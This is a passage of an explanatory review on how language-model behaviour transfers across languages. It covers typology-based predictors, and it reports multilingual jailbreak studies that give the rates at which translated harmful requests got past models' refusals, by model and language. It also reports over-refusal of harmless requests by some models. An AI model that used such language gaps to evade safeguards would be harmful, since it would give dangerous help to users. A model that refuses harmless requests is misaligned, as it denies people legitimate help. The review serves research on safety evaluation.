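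Poor tokenization therefore does not explain the gap. Script may not explain it either, because Arabic and Chinese are also further from English in grammar and ancestry than French and German are. The experiment also weakens the case that representation alignment is what produces transfer, since alignment rose substantially and transfer did not rise with it.

### Predicting the matrix from typology

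Harmsen and colleagues, whose comparison of typology with other factors came up earlier, were predicting the ATLAS scores. They chose the 24 languages that Grambank documents well and counted the two directions of each pair separately. Their main model was a random forest, the average of 200 decision trees. Each tree sorts language pairs by a series of questions, such as whether the source language has definite articles. Harmsen and colleagues hid one language at a time, trained the forest on the remaining pairs, and compared its predictions for the hidden ones with the ATLAS scores. They did the same with several simpler predictors:

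| Predictor | Correlation with ATLAS scores |
|---|---|
| Random forest: 387 typological features | 0.705 |
| Random forest: script, family, branch, region and Wikipedia size | 0.620 |
| Overlap in short character sequences | 0.225 |
| Subword overlap | 0.222 |
| Cosine distance from lang2vec (syntax and sounds) | 0.148 |
| Overlap in whole words | 0.142 |
| Script alone | 0.138 |
| Six URIEL distances combined | 0.095 |

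The gap between the two forests is not statistically significant (95% interval −0.11 to 0.41). Much of it came from tuning, because Harmsen and colleagues had chosen the forests' settings by their scores on the hidden languages. When they chose the settings using only the training languages, the typology forest scored 0.580 and the control forest 0.571.

Typology was not just a proxy for script, however. The forest did at least as well on pairs with different scripts (0.728) as on pairs with the same script (0.600), and it still worked when all the languages in a script were held out together. Script was still important for the average level of transfer. It was the only significant predictor when Harmsen and colleagues averaged the two directions of each pair and entered typology, script, ancestry and geography together.

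### Why many features predict better than one distance

Transfer between two languages depends on which one is the source. Longpre and colleagues found it highly asymmetric between Chinese and Persian, for example. A single distance would give the same prediction for both directions, but the forest can give two different ones because its inputs describe the source, the target and each feature on which they differ. A distance also counts every feature equally, while a tree can ignore most of them or use one feature only when another is present.

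Some languages are poor sources for almost every target, which is the biggest obstacle to predicting transfer from a single distance. Korean, Japanese, Welsh, Mandarin and Pashto had average scores between −1.22 and −0.75 as sources, while the other 19 languages had averages between −0.23 and 0.02. Welsh and English have almost the same average typological similarity to the other languages (0.659 and 0.661), yet English was the best source and Welsh one of the worst. A random forest can find combinations of features that identify the poor sources.

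This also makes the forest's success weaker evidence that grammar causes transfer. A long list of features can identify a language, so when only one language in a pair is held out, the forest can reuse what it learned about the other one from the training pairs. Script, family and region also identify languages fairly well, which may be why the control did almost as well. When neither language was in the training data, the typological forest's correlation fell to about 0.41, which Harmsen and colleagues treat as their estimate for unseen languages.

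They also found that the features were largely interchangeable. The best single feature reached 0.622, or 0.467 when they selected it without using the hidden language. The list of the most important features changed almost completely depending on which language they hid. They conclude that hundreds of correlated features carry one coarse signal. The comparison with single distances was uneven, because they put the distances into linear models, which cannot fit all the patterns that a forest can.

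### Separating typology from resources and script

English might be the best source because of its grammar or because its text is plentiful and good. To separate the two, Harmsen and colleagues split each score into two parts:

$$\text{score} = b + T$$

They used a linear regression to estimate $b$, the score expected from the number of Wikipedia articles in each language, whether the scripts differ, and how far apart the languages are in ancestry and geography. They then trained a forest of decision trees to predict the remainder, $T$, from typology. Marathi, for example, had an average score of −0.11 as a source language. The regression predicted about −0.47, so Marathi's adjusted score was 0.36, the highest of all. The adjustment moved English from first place to eleventh.

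Harmsen and colleagues present this as a diagnostic and do not recommend Marathi as a training language. Their regression explained 12% of the variation in the languages it was fitted to and almost none in held-out languages. Since $b$ includes ancestry, $T$ covers only part of typological distance.

The number of articles in the target language had almost no weight in $b$. This is weak evidence against the data-share explanation, because every bilingual model in ATLAS got half its training text from the target language, however rare that language is online. In a chat model's pretraining mixture, one language's share can be thousands of times larger than another's.

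### Shared grammar inside models

In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues tested whether models use the same internal mechanisms for different languages, which correlations between languages cannot show. They edited the internal representations of four models with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters, using 15 languages and three constructions: verbs that agree with their subject in number, pronouns that match the gender of a name, and clauses such as "what she saw".

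For the first construction, they began with pairs such as "The man near the cabinet", which should continue with "is", and "The men near the cabinet", which should continue with "are". They then searched for a direction $a$ in the model's representations that carried the difference, and made this edit:

$$b_{\text{new}} = b + (s \cdot a - b \cdot a)\,a$$

Here $b$ is the representation of the singular phrase at one layer and position, $s$ is that of the plural phrase, and $a$ has length 1. The edit replaces the part of $b$ that lies along $a$ with the matching part of $s$ and leaves the rest unchanged. If the model now favours "are", the direction controls grammatical number. Boguraev and colleagues then applied the direction they found in English to phrases in Italian, Bulgarian and other languages.

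The edits worked across languages in all four models. They had a much weaker effect in control tests that used unrelated words as the possible continuations or a different construction. They worked better between languages with similar syntax at every sentence position Boguraev and colleagues examined, while belonging to the same family gave a clear advantage at only some. The edits carried over between languages that use different scripts, so shared tokens cannot fully explain the transfer.

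Boguraev and colleagues measured syntactic distance as the cosine distance between lang2vec's syntax vectors. A similar distance that also covered the languages' sounds had predicted the ATLAS scores badly. One likely reason syntactic distance predicted transfer better in Boguraev and colleagues' regression is that the regression gave each source and target language its own baseline. This removes the effect of languages that are poor sources for every target, so the distance only has to explain what is specific to each pair.

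Boguraev and colleagues also compared typology with the amount of pretraining text, in the one model whose training data is public. Languages whose syntax was more typical of the group shared more with the others, with correlations of 0.59, 0.85 and 0.75 for the three constructions. The correlations with the amount of text were 0.23, 0.72 and 0.20. These figures rest on only 7 to 13 languages, most of them well resourced, and the models were already at least 90% accurate on 115 of 128 tests of the constructions. The study therefore provides little evidence about languages that a model barely understands. Languages with similar syntax also tended to share more tokens and more related words, and the study had too little data to separate these factors.

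### Why refusals may transfer differently

Most safety training starts from English, so differences between source languages, which helped predict the ATLAS scores, matter much less. The amount of text in the target language, which ATLAS held roughly constant, varies enormously. ATLAS also measures what a model learns about one language from reading another, while safety training teaches a model to decide how to respond to requests it can usually already read.

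Haj Ahmed, Zhang and Grissom (2026), in *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer*, ran an experiment closer to safety training. They trained seven models on multiple-choice reading questions in Arabic dialects, then tested them on 100 questions in each of three other Semitic languages (Hebrew, Amharic and Maltese) and three unrelated languages (French, Japanese and Korean). If typology determined this kind of transfer, the Semitic languages should have gained most.

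Training the seven models on Arabic improved their accuracy in Semitic languages by 8.2 points less than in the other languages, after controlling for starting accuracy. Hebrew, whose script works like the Arabic one, had no significant advantage. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B improved from 45.3% to 78.8% on average, with gains of 44 points in Hebrew, 33 in French, 32 in Korean and 22 in Amharic. The models that gained most from the training gained about as much when they simply reasoned before answering. Haj Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the Arabic training had mainly taught the models the format of the task.

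If refusal training works the same way, similarity to English should matter less than the grammar studies suggest, and a model's command of the target language should matter more. The findings in Philippy and colleagues' review are consistent with this. The amount of target-language pretraining text correlated strongly with transfer in question answering and in judging whether one sentence follows from another, but less strongly in tagging and parsing. Recognising a harmful request is more like the first two tasks.

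The model's command of each language also limited its results in the Arabic experiment. After training, GPT-OSS-120B answered 91% of the French questions correctly but only 52% of the Amharic ones. It scored 73% in Maltese, which makes up a tiny share of Common Crawl but uses the Latin alphabet and has many Italian and English loanwords. The amount of text was therefore probably not the only limit. More direct evidence comes from experiments that convert pretraining text to the Latin alphabet, and from transfer matrices for refusal and for hate-speech detection, such as the one in *When Does Hate Transfer?* (2026).

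## Failure rates by language in released models

Most direct evidence on safety behaviour comes from tests in which researchers send translated harmful requests to models that developers have already released.

### The first tests, in 2023

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, machine-translated 520 harmful requests into 12 languages. They sent them to the June 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 and labelled the answers by hand. The attack success rate was 79% for four low-resource languages combined, against 1% in English. The combined figure counts a request as a success if GPT-4 gave a harmful answer in any of the four languages. The rates for single languages were much lower:

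| Language | Script | Harmful answer | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | Latin | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% |
| Scots Gaelic | Latin | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% |
| Hmong | Latin | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% |
| Guarani | Latin | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% |
| Bengali | Bengali | 13.3% | 80.8% | 6.0% |
| Thai | Thai | 10.4% | 86.0% | 3.7% |
| Hebrew | Hebrew | 7.1% | 91.9% | 1.0% |
| Hindi | Devanagari | 6.5% | 91.9% | 1.5% |
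| Arabic | Arabic | 3.7% | 93.9% | 2.5% |
| Chinese | Chinese | 2.7% | 96.0% | 1.4% |
| Ukrainian | Cyrillic | 2.3% | 96.0% | 1.7% |
| English | Latin | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% |
| Italian | Latin | 0.6% | 99.2% | 0.2% |

The combined failure rates were 79% for the low-resource tier, 22% for the medium tier and 11% for the high tier. The low-resource tier covers four languages, and four independent chances of failure would have produced a similar combined rate, 84%. Lemofouet and colleagues contrast the 79% with rates below 15% in high-resource languages, but those rates are for single languages.

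The amount of text in each language fits these results much better than script or ancestry does. All four low-resource languages use the Latin alphabet, like English, but Italian is the only one of the other eight that does. Scots Gaelic is Indo-European, also like English, yet GPT-4 gave harmful answers in it far more often than in Thai, Hebrew, Arabic or Chinese, which are unrelated to English.

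Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, asked native speakers to translate 315 harmful requests into nine languages, three per tier, and used GPT-4 to judge the answers. They tested ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and GPT-4, then three open models:

| Model | English | High tier | Medium tier | Low tier | Garbled or irrelevant, low tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
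| ChatGPT | 0.6% | 4.3% | 11.3% | 14.9% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4 | 1.0% | 3.6% | 4.1% | 10.2% | 6.4% |
| Llama 2 Chat (7B) | 0.6% | 2.2% | 4.6% | 1.7% | 33.1% |
| Vicuna | 57.1% | 40.3% | 42.8% | 28.8% | 61.8% |
| SeaLLM-v2 | 1.3% | 4.9% | 12.0% | 20.9% | 45.3% |

ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave harmful answers about three times as often in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. For ChatGPT, much of this gap comes from Bengali, where its rate was 28.3%. Its rates in Swahili (7.9%) and Javanese (8.6%) were close to its rate in high-resource Vietnamese (7.9%) and well below its rate in medium-resource Thai (18.1%).

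The two studies tested the same version of GPT-4 and got similar results for the languages they share. The model gave harmful answers to 13.3% of Bengali requests in one study and 12.7% in the other, and to 3.7% and 3.5% of Arabic requests. However, Yong and colleagues put Bengali in the medium tier, while Deng and colleagues put it in the low tier.

### What has changed since

*Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter, 2025) tested six models in ten languages, partly with the 520 requests that Yong and colleagues had used. GPT-4o, a 2024 successor to GPT-4, gave harmful answers to 0.8% of the Bengali requests and 0.2% of the Arabic and Chinese ones. These rates are much lower than GPT-4's, although the two studies used different judges. The requests had also been public since 2023, so OpenAI may have trained on them or on similar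 ones.

Small open models still gave harmful answers far more often in some languages than in English. On the same requests, Llama 3.1 8B had a harmful answer rate of 52% in Bengali and 1.7% in English, while Qwen2.5-7B had a rate of 51% in Telugu and 0.6% in English.

In *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages* (May 2026), Marx and Dunaiski sent single requests in English, Afrikaans, Swahili, Zulu and Xhosa to seven commercial models from 2024 and early 2025. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time in any language, with rates of 17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili. Every model had its lowest rate in English, but the effect of language was not statistically significant, either for the models together (p = 0.089) or for any one of them.

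Marx and Dunaiski tested only the 47 requests that machine translation preserved best, so the two DeepSeek rates represent about eight and six harmful answers. The 95% interval for the Zulu rate is roughly 9% to 31%. Requests that translate well may also be simpler than the rest.

Marx and Dunaiski infer that safeguards have improved by comparing their Swahili results with the 83.5% failure rate that Deng and colleagues measured for ChatGPT in 2023, but that rate came from requests with an added instruction designed to defeat safeguards. For plain requests in Swahili, the 2023 rates were 7.9% for ChatGPT and 6.4% for GPT-4, both lower than DeepSeek's 13.0%. The evidence for improvement is stronger in Zulu, where Yong and colleagues had measured 53% for GPT-4.

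Afrikaans and Swahili each make up 0.0095% of Common Crawl and use the Latin alphabet, but only Afrikaans is closely related to English, so comparing them could in principle test the effect of typology. DeepSeek's rate was below 10% in Afrikaans and 13.0% in Swahili, as typology would predict. But it was also below 10% in Xhosa, which is closely related to Zulu and has even less text. With so few requests, both differences could be due to chance.

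### A regression on 24 European languages

Kanepajs and colleagues tested data share more formally, using a regression with its logarithm as the only predictor. They machine-translated 100 harmful requests, and 100 harmless ones that models often mistake for harmful, into the other official EU languages. They sent both sets to five leading models of 2024 and used GPT-4o mini to classify the answers.

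The slope $\beta_1$ describes how the odds of a harmful request being accepted (acceptances divided by all other answers) change with the share. The paper doesn't state the base of the logarithm, but only natural logarithms fit the reported p-values. With base-10 logarithms, the standard error of GPT-4o's slope would be about 0.09 and its p-value about 0.1, whereas the paper reports a value below 0.001. The effect of a tenfold smaller share on GPT-4o's odds is therefore

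$$\frac{\text{odds at share } s/10}{\text{odds at share } s} = e^{-\beta_1 \ln 10} = e^{0.15 \times 2.303} \approx 1.41$$

The shares must also be percentages, not fractions. With percentages, the equation predicts that GPT-4o will accept 8.7% of harmful requests in Latvian. In a separate check, it accepted 7.4% (19 of 256). With fractions, the equation predicts 16%.

The fitted rates below use English's share of 43.8% and Maltese's of 0.0044%:

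| Model | Slope | Adjusted p-value | Odds multiplier for a tenfold smaller share | Fitted acceptance, English | Fitted acceptance, Maltese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.15 | below 0.001 | 1.41 | 3.6% | 13.1% |
| Mistral Large 2 | −0.19 | below 0.001 | 1.55 | 3.7% | 18.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −0.10 | 0.37 | 1.26 | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −0.10 | 0.37 | 1.26 | 0.9% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.87 | 5.5% | 3.2% |

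The simpler regression on 24 acceptance rates also gave significant slopes for GPT-4o (p = 0.011) and Mistral Large 2 (p = 0.001), and for no other model.

Data share may have an effect even where the slope isn't significant. Claude and Gemini each accepted only about 1% of harmful requests, roughly 30 out of 2,400, which is too few to estimate a slope precisely. The standard errors are about 0.10 for Claude and 0.09 for Gemini, so either model could have the same slope as GPT-4o. But Llama accepted about 4% of harmful requests, and its slope, with a standard error of about 0.05, is well outside the range of GPT-4o's.

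Gemini's low acceptance rate came with frequent refusals of harmless requests. For a language with 1% of Common Crawl, about the share of Czech, the simpler regression gives a refusal rate on harmless requests of 89% for Gemini, 71% for Claude and 37% for GPT-4o. Because Gemini refuses nearly everything, its rates have little room to vary between languages. None of the five models refused harmless requests significantly more often in languages with less text.

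The regression did not include typological distance, which may account for part of the slopes. English, Irish and Maltese supply about two thirds of the variation in log data share, so they strongly influence the result. English has the most text and is the language from which distance is measured. Maltese has the least text and Irish the second least, and both differ typologically from English, since Maltese is a Semitic language and Irish usually puts the verb first. A regression on typological distance might therefore have found a similar slope.

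Irish and Maltese were also the only two EU languages that OpenAI and Google did not list as supported in their chatbots. If support includes safety training, the models may not have received it in these languages. Two models accepted more harmful requests in languages with less text online, but the regression cannot show whether the shortage of text was the cause.

### Accuracy as a predictor

Atil and colleagues also compared safety with how well each model knows a language, which they measured by accuracy on MMMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge in many languages. Across six models and eight languages, harmful answers to HarmBench, a set of 200 harmful requests, were usually rarer where accuracy was higher. The rank correlation between accuracy and the rate of harmful answers was −0.70.

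A model's accuracy in a language should predict its safety in that language better than the language's share of web text does, because accuracy reflects the effects of data filtering, text in related languages and later training. Swahili's share of Common Crawl is the same for every developer, but GPT-4o, which had 73% accuracy in Swahili, gave harmful answers to 5.5% of the Swahili requests, while Llama 3.1 8B, which had 40% accuracy, gave them to 45%.

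However, the −0.70 mixes differences between languages with differences between models. GPT-4o may be both more accurate and safer than a small Llama model because OpenAI spent more on training of every kind. The published rates allow a separate calculation for each model, which removes this problem. The last column ranks the same languages by data share instead, treating Spanish, German and Chinese as tied:

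| Model | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with data share |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | −0.98 | −0.98 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.97 | −0.93 |
| GPT-4o | −0.83 | −0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.74 | −0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.72 | −0.65 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.31 | 0.37 |

In five of the six models, harmful answers were rarer in languages where the model was more accurate. The exception was Sonnet 4, which was most accurate in English but also had its highest rate of harmful answers there, tied with Swahili. Accuracy predicted harmful answers only slightly better than data share did, and with eight languages the difference could easily be chance. In this study, the main advantage of accuracy over data share is that it can also account for differences between models.

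Competence also affects whether a model can give a harmful answer at all:

$$P(\text{harmful answer}) = (1 - P(\text{refusal})) \times P(\text{usable answer} \mid \text{no refusal})$$

A model that is more competent in a language tends to refuse more requests in it, but its answers are also more usable when it doesn't refuse. In the 2023 test, GPT-4 refused only 4.6% of requests in Hmong, and 30% of its other responses were harmful. In Scots Gaelic it refused 45%, but 79% of its other responses were harmful. Its attack success rate, the share of all requests that produced a harmful response, was therefore lower in Hmong despite the fewer refusals.

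Vicuna, which had no specific safety training, shows the same effect. It gave harmful answers 57% of the time in English but 29% in the low tier, where most of its answers were garbled or irrelevant. Harmful answers can therefore be most common in languages that a model knows moderately well, and a single slope or correlation would not show this.

### Comparing languages with similar amounts of text

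The ten languages that Atil and colleagues tested allow a rough comparison of typology and data share. These are the rates of harmful answers on HarmBench:

| Language | Tier | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Average of four open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | High | 4.0% | 6.0% | 8.3% |
| Spanish | High | 4.0% | 4.0% | 8.4% |
| German | High | 3.0% | 2.5% | 12.3% |
| Chinese | High | 5.5% | 4.0% | 10.8% |
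| Arabic | Medium | 5.5% | 2.0% | 13.9% |
| Korean | Medium | 5.0% | 2.0% | 23.3% |
| Turkish | Medium | 6.0% | 5.0% | 28.4% |
| Swahili | Low | 5.5% | 6.0% | 33.6% |
| Bengali | Low | 8.0% | 1.5% | 38.0% |
| Telugu | Low | 4.0% | 2.5% | 45.6% |

German and Chinese both have plenty of text, but German is closely related to English and uses the same script, while Chinese is unrelated and uses a different one. Averaged over all six models, the failure rate was 9.1% in German and 8.8% in Chinese. Without the two models from Alibaba, a Chinese company, the averages were 8.3% in German and 9.3% in Chinese. The gap should be much larger if typological distance or script were the main influence.

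Swahili and Korean allow a similar comparison. Swahili has English-like word order and uses the Latin alphabet. Korean has neither feature, but there is far more text in Korean. Five of the six models gave fewer harmful answers in Korean than in Swahili. Script is also a poor predictor of harmful answers within the medium tier, where the open models gave them most often in Turkish, the only one of the three languages written in the Latin alphabet.

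Data share does not fully explain the differences between languages either. The open models gave harmful answers twice as often in Turkish as in Arabic, although both are in the medium tier. For GPT-4o and Sonnet 4, the rates in all ten languages lie between 1.5% and 8%, so there is little difference to explain.

### Figures from developers

Developers publish safety results for new models in system cards, which could in principle provide much better data by language. Anthropic published the *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to *Section 8*, an unofficial summary of its appendix, the model gave harmless responses to 97.84% of harmful requests, compared with 99.27% for Claude Opus 4.6, with minimal differences across seven languages.

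Differences between topics were much larger. Mythos Preview failed on more than 25% of requests about illegal and controlled substances, compared with less than 5% for Opus 4.6. An average over all topics could therefore hide a language gap confined to one topic.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. It also says that output quality varies by language. Its executive summary gives no safety results by language, and its table of contents lists multilingual tests only under capabilities.

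Even complete figures for seven languages would do little to distinguish between the four explanations. A correlation across seven languages has to exceed 0.75 to be significant, before controlling for any other factor. Failure rates as low as 2% would also make a correlation very hard to detect.

### The effect of training in the target language

Tests of released models measure the risk that users face in each language, and they can count against an explanation that wrongly predicts which languages have higher failure rates. However, they cannot show how much of a model's safety behaviour in a language transferred from other languages and how much came from direct training in that language.

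SeaLLM-v2, a model built for Southeast Asia, shows how much extra training in a language can matter. Its developers further pretrained and fine-tuned it in languages including Vietnamese, Thai and Javanese. In tests by Deng and colleagues, its rate of harmful answers was 2.9% in Vietnamese, 4.4% in Thai and 6.0% in Javanese, but 26.0% in Bengali and 30.5% in Swahili. Javanese, Bengali and Swahili are all in the low tier, so their shares of Common Crawl alone could not have predicted the difference between them.

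Lemofouet and colleagues attribute failures in low-resource languages to uneven pretraining, too little preference data from native speakers and poor transfer of the model's internal representations of safety. Any of these could produce the gaps in the tests above. To separate their effects, a researcher would need to know how much safety data each developer used in each language. Kanepajs and colleagues had difficulty finding out even which languages the developers of the five 2024 models supported, or what that support involved.

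## Models that fail more in English, and errors of translation and judging

If a developer trains refusals mainly in English, all four explanations predict that the model will be safest in English. Claude Sonnet 4 did not fit this pattern in the tests by Atil and colleagues. Zhang, Patel and colleagues found the same reversal in several other models and checked whether measurement errors could explain it (*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, 2026).

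The study used the 315 harmful requests that Deng and colleagues had asked native speakers to translate. It sent each request ten times in each of ten languages to 61 model configurations. A configuration is a model with particular settings for how random its answers are. The 16 models came from five families: GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. GPT-5.2 scored the 1.9 million responses from 1 (step-by-step help) to 5 (a clear refusal). Scores of 4 and 5 counted as safe, and the failure rate is the share that scored 1 to 3.

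### Item response theory

A pupil's exam mark depends on both the pupil's ability and the difficulty of the questions. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates the two separately from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In this study the models take the place of pupils, the requests are the questions, and a safe response is a right answer. The simplest version is

$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma(\theta - \beta), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

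Here $\theta$ is the model's general safety and $\beta$ is how hard the request is to handle safely. If they are equal, the model responds safely half the time. Zhang and colleagues added four terms:

$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\big(\alpha\,[(\theta + \delta) - (\beta + \gamma + \tau)]\big)$$

- $\alpha$ is how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones.
- $\delta$ is how much safer or less safe this model is in this language than in English.
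- $\gamma$ is how much harder the language makes all requests, for all models.
- $\tau$ is any extra difficulty of this particular request in this language.

In English, $\delta$, $\gamma$ and $\tau$ are 0. The example below uses the study's average $\theta$ (0.92) and $\alpha$ (2.72), and a request with $\beta$ = 0. The value of $\gamma$ is invented, but the values of $\delta$ and $\tau$ are typical of the study.

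| | Safety minus difficulty | Probability of a safe response |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.92 | 92% |
| Model less safe in the language (δ = −0.26) | 0.66 | 86% |
| Language harder for all models (γ = 0.20) | 0.46 | 78% |
| This request harder in the language (τ = 0.46) | 0 | 50% |

Since $\theta$ and $\beta$ are the same in both languages, a model handles a request more safely outside English exactly when $\delta$ is greater than $\gamma + \tau$.

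The responses alone cannot separate these terms, because raising $\gamma$ for Swahili by 0.3 and lowering $\tau$ by 0.3 for every Swahili request would leave all the probabilities unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore picked the 40 requests that behaved most similarly across languages and kept their $\tau$ close to 0. In simulations, this method worked well when translation made some requests harder and others easier. When translation made half of them harder and none easier, 60% of the requests the method picked had become harder, which is slightly worse than picking at random.

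The formula also assumes that a request separates models equally sharply in every language. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) gives reason to doubt this. The study fitted similar formulas to the answers of about 100 small open models on translated school mathematics problems. The ranking of problems by difficulty agreed fairly well across 11 languages (0.53 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), but the ranking by sharpness hardly agreed (0.19). Some of the $\tau$ values may therefore reflect differences in sharpness. The reversal also appears in the raw failure rates, so it does not depend on the formula.

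### Which models fail most in English

| Family | Configurations | Failed most often in English | Failure rate over all languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 16 | 16 | 5.3–28.1% |
| DeepSeek | 4 | 4 | 2.9–3.0% |
| Claude | 5 | 2 | 2.3–4.4% |
| GPT | 12 | 0 | 4.2–6.6% |
| Gemini | 24 | 0 | 3.5–11.8% |

English was the worst language for 22 of the 61 configurations. If language made no difference, English would be the worst of the ten languages for about six configurations. But configurations of the same model behave much alike, so the number of models better reflects the amount of evidence. With one configuration per model, English was worst for six of the 16 models.

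Grok had by far the largest gap, with a failure rate of 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali, its safest language. Its versions that answer without first reasoning failed 35.4% of the time in English and 18.8% in Bengali. Even their Bengali rate was higher than the overall rate of any configuration from another family, so the reversal reflects weak safeguards in English more than strong ones in Bengali. DeepSeek failed only about 3% of the time overall, so its reversal involves far fewer responses.

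Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with XSafety, the benchmark from *All Languages Matter*, which has different requests and six languages that were not in the first test. This time, 22 of 53 configurations failed most in English. These included eight GPT configurations that had not done so in the first test, while eight Grok configurations no longer did. The reversal appears on both benchmarks and in models from more than one developer, but the choice of requests affects which models show it.

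Open models also differ in direction. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, compared failure rates on English requests and on translated versions in up to 60 languages:

| Model | HarmBench, English | HarmBench, translated | WildGuard, English | WildGuard, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 6.7% | 5.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 0.8% | 3.2% |
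| Apertus 70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 3.2% | 14.2% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 2.8% | 10.7% |

The translated requests also differed from the originals in content, because the method removed the harmful terms, translated the rest and inserted new ones. The gap between languages for any one model therefore isn't purely an effect of language. But all the models received the same requests, so the opposite results for Llama and Olmo must come from differences between the models.

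Llama 3.3 70B does not always do worse in English. Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, found that the model gave harmful answers 16% of the time in English and 31% of the time in both Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin.

Language was a poor predictor of failure in the main study. Zhang and colleagues hid a fifth of the responses and tested how well simple averages predicted whether each was safe, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Each language's average failure rate scored 0.529, and each model's scored 0.701. Using a separate average for each model in each language raised the score only to 0.711. Knowing the request helped much more, and the average for each request in each language scored 0.894.

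### Why distance and data share do not predict the reversal

English matches itself perfectly on distance, script and subword overlap, and it has the most pretraining text. None of these factors can explain why Grok did worst in English while GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese. Distances between languages are the same for every developer, and xAI is very unlikely to have trained Grok on more Bengali text than English.

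Perfect transfer from English would make a model only as safe in Bengali as it is in English. If a model is safer in Bengali, something other than transfer must explain it.

The most likely cause is a difference in how developers trained their models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may have struck different balances between helpfulness and safety, although they did not test this. If a developer trained a model in English to answer more contentious requests, that willingness might carry over only partly to other languages, leaving the model more cautious in them. A developer could also have trained refusals directly in some of those languages.

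If willingness to answer transfers unevenly, data share or typology might explain where it transfers best, but Grok's results don't support data share. Bengali has more text online than Swahili or Javanese, so if data share were the explanation, Grok should have been more willing to answer in Bengali and failed more often. It failed less often in Bengali (12.3%) than in Swahili (14.7%) or Javanese (15.4%), though three languages are too few to settle the matter.

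### Misunderstood requests

Weak command of a language can also lower failure rates, as it did for GPT-4 in Hmong. To check whether this explained Grok's results, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini look for signs of incomprehension in Grok's responses in four languages:

| Language | Failed to understand | Failure rate | Failure rate without those responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.6% | 22.0% | 22.3% |
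| Javanese | 4.0% | 15.4% | 16.1% |
| Swahili | 1.8% | 14.7% | 15.0% |
| Bengali | 0.7% | 12.3% | 12.5% |

Misunderstood requests averaged 2.2% in the three languages other than English, far too few to explain the gap. Grok would have had to misunderstand about 31% of the Javanese requests and 44% of the Bengali ones for its failure rates on the rest to match its rate in English.

The check counted every refusal as genuine, and Zhang and colleagues had no harmless requests for comparison. Over-refusal is therefore a possible explanation, since Grok might refuse more requests of every kind in Bengali, as Qwen2.5-7B did in Yoruba.

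Failure to understand the request matters much more for weaker models. Anyanwu and colleagues had native speakers judge from each response whether the model had understood the request. Qwen3-32B gave harmful answers to 13% of requests in English and 1% in Yoruba, but it refused only 1% of the Yoruba requests and understood only 8%. With about 120 responses per language, that is roughly one harmful answer and ten understood requests in Yoruba. The proportion is about the same as in English, but ten requests are far too few to measure a rate.

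Comprehension is hard to score when a model refuses, because a short refusal gives an annotator little evidence of understanding. GPT-4o mini appeared to understand 50% of requests in English and 72% in Yoruba, though it is unlikely to know Yoruba better than English. It refused 47% of the English requests and only 1% of the Yoruba ones.

### Errors of translation

Native speakers rated 945 of the main study's translated requests, in Chinese, Thai and Bengali. They found serious errors in 40 and noticeable problems in another 66, even though human translators had translated the whole set. Poor translations had an average $\tau$ of 0.58, compared with 0.13 for good ones.

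Across all requests, however, translation quality was only weakly related to the gaps. Its correlation with $\tau$ was about −0.10 on automatic measures, which accounts for about 1% of the variation, and −0.01 on native speakers' ratings. The number of tokens relative to English had no detectable relationship with $\tau$. These results concern only differences between requests. If translations into Javanese were worse for every request, or a tokenizer split all Javanese text into small pieces, the effect would appear in $\gamma$ instead.

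A few bad translations still produced very large gaps. The Bengali version of one request about car theft translated "hot-wire" as "warm" and had a $\tau$ of 8.20. In another request, "drugs" became "medicine", and $\tau$ was 5.19. Among the 50 largest gaps in the three languages, six involved serious mistranslations, compared with about two expected by chance.

Such outliers can distort conclusions about types of harm. Zhang and colleagues report that the largest gaps tend to involve physical crimes, led by theft, with an average $\tau$ of 4.02 among the 100 largest gaps. But at least seven of the 18 theft entries are the car theft request in different languages. Without those seven, the average for theft falls to about 2.1, slightly below that for discrimination (2.17).

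Some large gaps remained even when the translation was perfect. Native speakers examined 30 such cases and found a possible cultural cause in 12, such as a reference to an American institution that readers elsewhere might not know.

Mistranslation is unlikely to explain why some models fail more in English, because it tends to raise measured failure rates in other languages. When a translation loses the harmful meaning, the model is less likely to refuse, and the judge may still count its answer as harmful. Correcting these errors would probably lower the rates outside English and widen the gap.

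### Errors of judging

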